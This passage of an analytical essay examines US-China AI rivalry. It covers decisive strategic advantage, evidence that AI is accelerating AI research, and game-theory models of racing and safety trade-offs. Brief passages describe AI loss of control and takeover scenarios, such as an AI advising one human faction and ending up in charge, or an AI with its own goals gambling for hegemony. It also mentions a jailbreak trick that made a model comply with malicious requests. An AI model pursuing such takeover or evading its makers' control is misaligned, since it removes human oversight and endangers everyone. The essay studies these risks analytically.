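Better evidence would come from what officials measure and fund. One commenter on the forum post argues that five-year plans matter more than other policies because they feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders. If so, the targets set for those leaders should indicate what the state is pursuing. Targets for the number of factories using AI would support the adoption reading, while a deadline for a model to reach a set level of performance across most kinds of intellectual work would support Johnson's.

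The allocation of chips would reveal even more about the state's aims. According to Triolo, the five-year plan covers very large computing clusters as well as cheaper computing for small and medium-sized firms. Opening the large clusters to thousands of customers would promote adoption, whereas reserving one for a single laboratory's training run for months, while paying customers waited, would sacrifice growth for a better model. The drafters also want to start major national science projects for 2035 early. A project for general AI with its own budget and leadership would be much stronger evidence than the present clause.

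If the programme were secret, outsiders would probably see none of these signs.

### How the aims compete

The five aims often call for different uses of the same chips, engineers and models. The table shows what a Chinese programme would probably look like if each aim were its top priority. It is an inference from the evidence above, not a description of existing plans.

| Aim that comes first | Main use of scarce chips | Treatment of the best models | Likely form of state control |
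|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Serving companies and the public | Cheap and often open | Steering |
| Independence | Whatever helps Chinese chips to improve | Adapted to Chinese hardware, even if this delays them | Steering, with state command of chip projects |
| Military strength | Specialised systems, and models for hacking | Secret where secrecy helps | Separate military contracts |
| Security of party rule | Surveillance and approved public services | Released only after inspection | Inspection and control of access |
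| First to AGI | A few enormous training runs | Used internally and withheld from rivals | Command of one laboratory or a merged group |

The aims of growth and reaching AGI first compete most directly for computing power, because chips that are serving customers cannot train a new model at the same time. The conflict eases if revenue from customers is spent on more chips, which is roughly how Johnson expects the two aims to reinforce each other. Growth also conflicts with military secrecy, since a model that only the army may use brings in no revenue and does not improve factories. Independence slows progress towards AGI in the short run but makes the armed forces less vulnerable to sanctions.

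Party security can conflict with all the other aims. Inspections delay products, and travel limits make it harder for researchers to learn from colleagues abroad. Leaders might deny even the party's own army an autonomous system if they doubted that the system would always obey them. When Beijing blocked the sale of Manus, it put control ahead of a founder's profits and foreign investors' confidence, both of which matter for growth.

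The documents and Beijing's conduct suggest that growth and independence guide most of its everyday decisions on AI. Party security works more like a veto, which leaders use when something frightens them. The military also buys what it needs, and the state treats AGI as a possibility, funding it modestly and leaving it mainly to companies. This order of priorities explains why Beijing has continued to allow open models while restricting foreign purchases and travel. It does not explain the secrecy around the chip project, but there are other reasons to hide a project to copy foreign machines.

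The order of these aims could change quickly. A clear American lead in military AI would strengthen the case for a crash programme, while unrest that officials blamed on a chatbot would be a reason to slow down. Either event could end with the government taking command of a leading laboratory. If it were responding to an American lead, it would give the laboratory more chips and tell it to work faster. After unrest, it might take over mainly to stop the researchers from going further, but a foreign intelligence service that saw only the takeover could easily mistake it for the start of a race.

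## Decisive strategic advantage: what it would take

A state would gain most from reaching AGI first if it could then dominate all the others. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called this position a decisive strategic advantage. He defined it as technological and other advantages that together would let their holder dominate the whole world. He was thinking mainly of a superintelligent AI or the project that built it, but policy writers now apply the idea to states. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first in a series of essays on how anyone could gain one, much AI policy thinking assumes that a large enough lead in AI would let its holder disempower every opponent.

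The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may take much more than the ability to destroy, because the dominant power might also have to be safe from any present or future attack. A country with a few hundred nuclear missiles can destroy its enemies' cities but cannot make those enemies obey. The advantage also depends on the time and place. Weapons that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, because a state has to overcome the defences its rivals have when it acts.

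Several related terms describe something weaker or different:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Being ahead at the moment | An American model six months ahead of the best Chinese one |
| First-mover advantage | A benefit of having been early that lasts after rivals catch up | A chip maker for whose products everyone has already written software |
| Military superiority | The ability to defeat a rival's forces in battle | The US-led coalition against Iraq in 1991 |
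| Decisive strategic advantage | Enough superiority to dominate the whole world | Disputed, with the United States in 1945 as the usual candidate |
| Singleton | A world with one decision-maker at the top | A world government |

A state might have a decisive strategic advantage and choose not to use it. A singleton, another of Bostrom's terms, could also come about by treaty, without any state ever having had such an advantage.

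### The argument in four premises

The argument that AI could give one state this advantage has four premises:

1. AI can speed up its own development.
2. A small lead then becomes a large one.
3. The large lead turns into usable power.
4. The leader uses that power before rivals catch up or strike.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only a 24 percent chance.

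In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that AI could give a state a decisive advantage. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war that lasted 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would turn a short lead in AI into a long lead in weapons.

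At that rate, a one-year lead in AI is worth at least ten years of ordinary military progress, and a lead of two or three years would give an advantage like the one the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would be worth only about five years. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months could be decisive, but only if AI advances very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it.

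In the Gulf War, the coalition had military superiority over Iraq but did not achieve domination. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had bombed it for more than five weeks before the ground war began, yet Saddam Hussein was still in power afterwards. When the United States occupied Iraq in 2003, it spent years fighting much worse-equipped insurgents.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

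The best evidence for the first premise comes from Anthropic, where staff of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews, studied internal data, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that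 Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. He considers the current twofold speed-up several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027* and sees no clear bottleneck.

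The measurement behind METR's estimate does not support that much confidence. It is a combined score from many tests, which Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a figure of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

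The wider trend looks steadier. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A runaway process would make the line curve upwards. But a straight line fitted to two years of data can hide a recent acceleration, and tests may miss part of the change. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

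A large speedup in programming can produce a much smaller speedup in research. Suppose that researchers spend half their time writing code, and that AI makes this part eight times as fast. A project then takes 56 percent of its original time, so research is only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace, unless AI also sped up the other half of the work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for their results. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a division of opinion around an expert workshop in July 2025. Some observers expect fully automated research and rapid acceleration, while others regard AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

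The evidence from 2026 makes a modest acceleration likely at one leading company. It does not show that the acceleration will feed on itself.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

The second premise depends on the pace of progress. If the leader's AI doubles in capability every *d* months, and a rival follows the same path *L* months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). The table gives this factor for three values of *L*.

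| Doubling time | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 months | 2.2 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 1 month | 16 | 64 | 512 |

A six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of only about 1.4 if the doubling time is a year, but by a factor of 64 if it is one month. This is why people who expect explosive progress worry about leads that would hardly matter in most industries.

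The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from *METR Time Horizons*, which analyses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a person would need for it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At this pace, a leader six months ahead could handle a ten-hour task when its rival could handle a three-hour one. That lead would be valuable to a software company but is nowhere near enough to take over the world.

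If AI doubled the pace of research once more, the factor for a six-month lead would rise from 3.3 to about 11. Reaching 64 would take a pace three and a half times the present one. The calculation is also limited because capability has no agreed measure. METR's tasks mostly involve programming, and a model that can handle tasks 64 times as long does not give its owner 64 times the military power.

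The formula assumes that both sides progress at the same speed. Suppose instead that both sides' capabilities double every six months, with the leader six months ahead, and that the leader's then begin to double every three months. A year later the leader is eight times as capable as the follower, up from twice. The leader was at the follower's current level nine months earlier, but the follower, at its current pace, would need 18 months to reach the leader's current level. AI that speeds up its own development could therefore widen a lead in months as well as in capability.

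But the follower may get the same help from AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Such code makes research experiments faster and cheaper. If Chinese developers can automate their own research a few months after the Americans do, both sides speed up. The American lead then stays about the same in months, but the gap in capability widens because each month brings more progress.

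### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI used its index to measure the gap from 2023 to the end of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) identified the American models that GLM-5.2 most resembled. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* uses Epoch AI's method to place Kimi K3 relative to the US frontier.

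| Estimate | Chinese models | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each date, 2023–25 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 by the longer trend |

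Other accounts make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Business Today (2026), called it "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. These figures compare test scores, and a 3 percent difference can represent a few weeks' progress or many months', depending on how fast scores are rising. The choice of tests matters too. On an index weighted towards everyday uses such as short programming tasks, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind.

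The gap may also be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months, and cited export controls and an American crackdown on copying among the causes.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. China could need longer than that to reach the present American level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* projects that Moonshot and Z.ai will match the first version of Mythos in late December 2026, almost nine months after its launch. Z.ai's Tang Jie made a similar prediction in June. Comparisons of published models can understate the American lead, because Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos since 24 February, six weeks before the launch. They can equally miss unpublished Chinese models.

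The United States also has an advantage in computing power, which a gap measured in months does not capture. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. A Chinese developer with a model as good as an American one might therefore still run fewer copies of it to do research or hacking.

On present estimates, then, American AI can do tasks about two to six times as long as Chinese AI can. The second premise is not yet true, but it could become true if progress sped up severalfold, especially if it did so only in the United States.

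### Cyber attack

Hacking is the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into usable power, because a model can start work as soon as it is trained. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking could shut down the armed forces of states without superintelligence. The American lead is also easy to see in hacking. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, CAISI gave the first version of Mythos 57.2 and GLM-5.2 21.4. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models.

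But breaking into a country's computers does not give an attacker control of the country. Armed forces keep some of their most important systems off the internet, and a large attack would show the victim which flaws to repair. The victim would still have its soldiers, ships and missiles when its computers came back. An attacker would have to use force during the disruption, and a nuclear-armed victim might respond with whatever weapons still worked. Hacking seems more useful for preparing or assisting another attack than for achieving domination by itself.

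### Disarming nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to domination because they let a weaker state do unbearable damage to a stronger one. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would overcome even this. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the lorries that carry mobile missiles. Millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons behind enemy lines, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile the enemy had.

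Submarines are hard to find because seawater absorbs light and radio waves and the ocean is full of noise. Mobile missiles are hard to find because they move between tunnels, forests and garages, and are mixed with decoys. AI can find faint patterns in sensor data, but it cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up. The attacker would therefore need enormous numbers of new sensors as well as a better model, and installing the sensors would take time and could alert the rival.

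The attack would also have to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 100 submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. On average one survives, and a single submarine can carry a dozen or more nuclear missiles. Even with a 99.9 percent chance against each target, the attacker would face about a one in ten risk of retaliation.

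Real failures would be correlated. A single mistake in the plan might spare half the launchers, and a successful attack on the rival's command system might disable them all. The attacker's missile defences could stop some of the missiles fired by the surviving launchers. But the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, and a rival that saw the danger could build more launchers, spread them out, or prepare to fire as soon as it detected an attack.

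This doesn't prove that deterrence will last. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that technology decades ahead of its time might provide methods nobody has thought of. The leading state might also get its way without attacking, if the rival government came to believe that its own weapons would fail. But either possibility depends on a far larger lead than six months at the present pace, and a government relying on that lead would risk losing its own cities if it was wrong.

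### New weapons

Aschenbrenner's third route is a rapid series of inventions, including swarms of autonomous drones and new weapons of mass destruction. The new weapons of mass destruction would mostly add to destructive power, which several states already have. Drones and robots are more useful for domination because they can occupy territory as well as attack it.

But somebody has to manufacture them, and automated scientists cannot shorten every step of testing a weapon, building a factory and training an army. At first, production would depend on ordinary factories and power stations, where China has the advantage. It makes most of the world's small commercial drones, and Aschenbrenner himself observes that in the decade before 2024 it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If the United States had the better designs and China the larger factories,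 neither would automatically have the stronger army.

A leader could reduce this problem by using AI to build robots that build more robots. But that would take years, during which rivals would see the factories and might copy the designs.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The slowest route to decisive advantage is to outgrow rivals economically, which would not need a war. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that automated labour could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after ten years. A country that began with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, and grew by 30 percent a year would have 77 percent of it after ten years if everyone else grew by 3 percent.

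States are much better placed than companies to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because a large state starts with far more resources and can defend them. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's book hosted by Katja Grace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have only a modest share of world output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. He also thought that an economically dominant company was much more likely to lose many of its assets by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources.

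But the calculation assumes that the rest of the world does not adopt the technology for ten years. If the rival also reaches 30 percent annual growth three years later, the leader ends up about twice as large, and the ratio then stops rising. With a delay of six months, the leader ends up only 12 percent larger. Outgrowing the world therefore requires keeping the technology from rivals for most of a decade. Even then, a much poorer rival would still have its nuclear weapons.

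Christiano described one exception. If AI research capacity abruptly came to be worth most of the world's wealth, a group with a tiny share of today's resources could end up with nearly everything. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw the change coming. By late 2026 investors and governments were spending hundreds of billions of dollars because they expected AI to become very valuable, so such a change would be hard to call a surprise.

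### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. That monopoly is the closest any state has come to the position Bostrom defines, but it did not lead to domination. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

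People who believe in decisive strategic advantage reply that the United States could have dominated the world but chose not to. One participant in the discussion that Grace hosted suggested that it could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few weapons and made more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942. This participant added that it also had a good air force and air defences, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Neither reader's comment rests on historical research, but the second identifies a weakness in the American nuclear monopoly. In its early years the United States had only a handful of bombs, and aeroplanes had to carry them past Soviet air defences.

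A state with the best AI might not have that shortage, since it could copy its model as often as its chips allowed. It could also attack computers in secret and without killing hundreds of thousands of people, which would make an attack easier for a democratic government to consider. But the nuclear monopoly lasted four years, about eight times as long as the current American lead in AI, and the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with during that time.

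The will to dominate matters as much as the means. A third participant, citing Bostrom's point about risk aversion, thought the United States would have refused a gamble with an even chance of world hegemony or destruction. An AI with its own goals might accept such a gamble. A government that wanted to dominate the world would also have to act before its rivals sabotaged its project or attacked.

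### The Spanish conquests

The favourite historical example on the other side is the conquests of Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro. Each landed in the Americas with a few hundred men in the early sixteenth century and brought down an empire of millions. One of Grace's readers argued that this was not a fluke, because it happened twice, and that it shows what a small group with superior technology can do.

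Others in the discussion gave more weight to different causes. The Spaniards took rulers hostage, and European diseases killed huge numbers of people who had no immunity. Tens of thousands of local allies fought alongside Cortés, including the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived in Peru just after a civil war.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied in the same discussion that an AI would also have human help. He suggested that its rise might look like a war between human factions in which it advised one side and somehow ended up in charge. This is a fair point about how a takeover could look, and Bostrom's definition allows for "other advantages" besides technology. But it weakens the argument that a lead in AI would be decisive, because a state that also needed epidemics, allies and a divided enemy could not count on dominating through better technology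 alone.

The Spaniards also did not keep their advantage everywhere. In southern Chile the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback and remained independent until the nineteenth century. The Aztec and Inca empires fell within a few years of first contact, before they could adapt. Unlike those empires, governments today have been watching one another's AI for years.

### Leaks

A lead is worth less if rivals can copy the technology. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, because spies had supplied the design. AI technology can reach rivals in more ways. According to CFR, US officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. The White House and the leading American laboratories also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Rivals can also use open-weight models without stealing anything,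 and Epoch AI finds that the best of these have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. In 2024 he judged the laboratories' security so poor that China could easily steal their algorithms or the weights of a finished model, and concluded that the United States must lock the laboratories down. Secrecy would help, since a rival cannot distil a model it has no access to. A thief who stole the weights would still need chips to run them at scale. But secrecy would also slow the leader's growth.

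The number of competitors behind the leader also matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. A lead is only the gap to the closest competitor, and if that competitor falls behind, another can take its place.

### Invention and adoption

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the countries that rose during the industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies. He disputes the idea that the inventor of an important technology gains the most power from it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic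 power. Ding attributes this largely to the United States' ability to train many ordinary engineers, who put new machinery to use across industries.

If AI follows this pattern, a country gains little from having the best model for a few months, and the country that uses AI most widely gains more over several decades. The two governments' strategies partly reflect the choice between building the best model and using AI widely. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), describes American laboratories as betting on expensive frontier models and China as focusing on open models and rapid deployment. Wide use also produces data and customers, which can help the country that is behind catch up.

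However, past technologies may be a poor guide if AI can do the work of the engineers needed to spread it. A factory without specialists could then rent AI systems to do their work, and adoption could take years instead of decades. Ding's argument also applies more to some routes to power than to others. An intelligence service can use a hacking model as soon as it is ready, even if the rest of the economy has not adopted AI. But outgrowing the rest of the world economically depends almost entirely on adoption, so a country with good factories and a slightly worse model could do it better than the country that invented the technology.

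## How rivalry between states becomes a race

A government that doubts AI will ever let one country dominate the world can still speed up its own programme because it fears what a rival might do with a lead. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds, and both may end up worse off. The United States, for example, restricts chip exports partly to keep advanced AI out of the Chinese army. China then starts a secret project to copy the machines that make the chips, which gives Washington a reason to tighten the restrictions.

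States in a security dilemma may respond by guarding secrets or securing supplies rather than racing. In a race, each side speeds up or takes more risk because it fears the other will get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set a stricter test for a race to AGI, which requires that a state's decisions about advanced AI be motivated mainly by the wish to reach AGI before others.

### Two games

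Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, has two simple models of the problem. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers below to describe how supporters of racing see the choice. Higher numbers are better, and the American result comes first.

| | China holds back | China races |
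|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a mere promise to hold back is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

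Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a different game fits superintelligence better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that races alone now gets a payoff of 2, compared with 10 if both states hold back. Each state does best by doing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and game theorists call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a deer together but only a hare alone. Both states might hold back or both might race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

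With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that China will too. That threshold is very low, and it depends on the value of 10 for holding back together, which is only an illustration. If that value were 3, the United States would have to be more than 50 percent sure that China would hold back.

### How fear of losing control changes the game

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they can no longer stop it. Fear of this changes the choice in the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose that racing leads to loss of control with probability *p*, and that this outcome is worth 0, the same as being dominated by a rival. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *p*), and racing together is worth 2(1 − *p*). Holding back together is still worth 3, so racing alone is worth more than that only if *p* is below 25 percent.

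| Believed risk of losing control | Racing alone | Both racing | Game | How sure a state must be of its rival to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 40% | 2.4 | 1.2 | Stag hunt | 67% |
| 70% | 1.2 | 0.6 | Stag hunt | 25% |

Two governments with the same weapons and ambitions can thus face either game, depending on how dangerous they believe the technology is, whether or not they are right.

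A race can start even if only one government thinks the risk is low. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 10 percent and Beijing puts it at 40. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both hold back, but it must now choose between racing, which it values at 1.2, and being dominated, which it values at 0, so it races too. Convincing one government of the danger therefore does little to prevent a race unless the other is also convinced.

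Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government races despite taking the danger seriously. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will accept the 10 percent risk, even though this also risks everyone else's survival.

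Some people would reject the assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that he set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and they fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 percent. A government that shared Compton's view might hold back even if its rival raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether it should.

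Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also adjust their table. They lower the value of racing together from 2 to 1, because it makes catastrophes more likely, and of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But a state that is sure its rival will hold back now gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, it still does better by racing too. Any doubt about the rival would therefore lead it to race. The game becomes a stag hunt only if racing alone is worse than holding back together. A large enough risk of losing control of the AI would make racing alone worse, because a state that races alone also faces that risk.

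### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

States can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that trade safety for speed.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

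In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper compares this to real AI research, in which developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
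- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss. This gives a safety level of *s* = μ/(*ne*), with a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 1 and the risk disappears.

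The model's most surprising result is that information about capability makes things worse. These are the risks of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
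| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level *s*, and the second team's enmity towards it is *e*. The second team can overtake only by reducing its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking if the leader's safety is at or below that level. The leader can therefore maintain more safety if its lead is wider or its rival hates it less.

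Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real governments, so the percentages are not forecasts. With μ = 2 instead of 1, for instance, two teams with full enmity and no information would be perfectly safe. The directions of the effects are more useful, although some can reverse. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

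Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce the danger. Governments could do that by creating national programmes, but this might also raise enmity. In the model, five laboratories with μ = 1, enmity *e* = 0.4 and no information have a safety level of 0.5. If they merge into two national projects and enmity stays the same, safety rises to 1. If the contest between nations raises enmity to 1, safety remains at 0.5 despite the merger.

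Later work adds choices that this model leaves out, where teams cannot decline to race, make agreements or attack each other. Katzke and Futerman let states hold back, and cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a 2025 model by the AI researcher Joe Carlsmith in which safety takes time as well as effort. Developers stay safe only while their AI's abilities remain within the range they know how to handle, so they must be able to stop development when tests show that the AI is about to exceed that range. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI systems before the next one arrives. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to act on a bad result.

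### The case for a wide lead

Aschenbrenner and the developer Anthropic both accept that a close race is dangerous and conclude that democracies should get further ahead. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety, while a country with a two-year lead could stop for six months at a critical point to make sure it could control its systems.

He considers a treaty unrealistic. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so cheating by building more would have gained either side little. If a few months' lead in superintelligence were decisive, a country that cheated with one secret project could become unbeatable. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous technology in return for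 a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in its affairs.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a target of 12 to 24 months for the American lead in 2028, which most current estimates put at about six months now. The paper proposes tightening chip controls, closing Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres, and stopping Chinese firms from training their models on the answers of American ones. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

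Anthropic expects close competition to push companies to release models without proper testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It also doubts the safety practices of Chinese laboratories. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and would profit from the policies it recommends. Its evidence also predates the autumn of 2026, when Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek became more cautious.

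Jeffrey Ding attacked the essay in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He doubts that a large American lead would be safer, and quotes Armstrong and colleagues in support. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams. Their model supports Anthropic's position on the size of a lead, because in it a leader takes fewer risks when its rivals can see that it is far ahead.

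Ding's better objection is that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety, especially if inspectors later needed features built into chips to check an agreement. In the model's terms, the controls widen the lead but raise enmity. For example, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 allow a safety level of 0.5. If the controls increase the lead to 0.3 but double enmity to 0.8, safety falls to about 0.38. The Cairo Review similarly argues that the more American companies insist that AI has catastrophic military potential and that the United States must stay decisively ahead, the more reason Beijing has to treat them as part of an American security project.

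Aschenbrenner argues that a rival who knows it will lose has no option but to bargain. Yet he also writes that countries will have a big incentive to disable each other's superintelligence clusters before anyone pulls away. A country that is sure to lose has the strongest incentive to do this.

A wide lead is also safer only if the leader gives up some of it to work on safety. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, which suggests that nobody has yet paused for six months to do that work.

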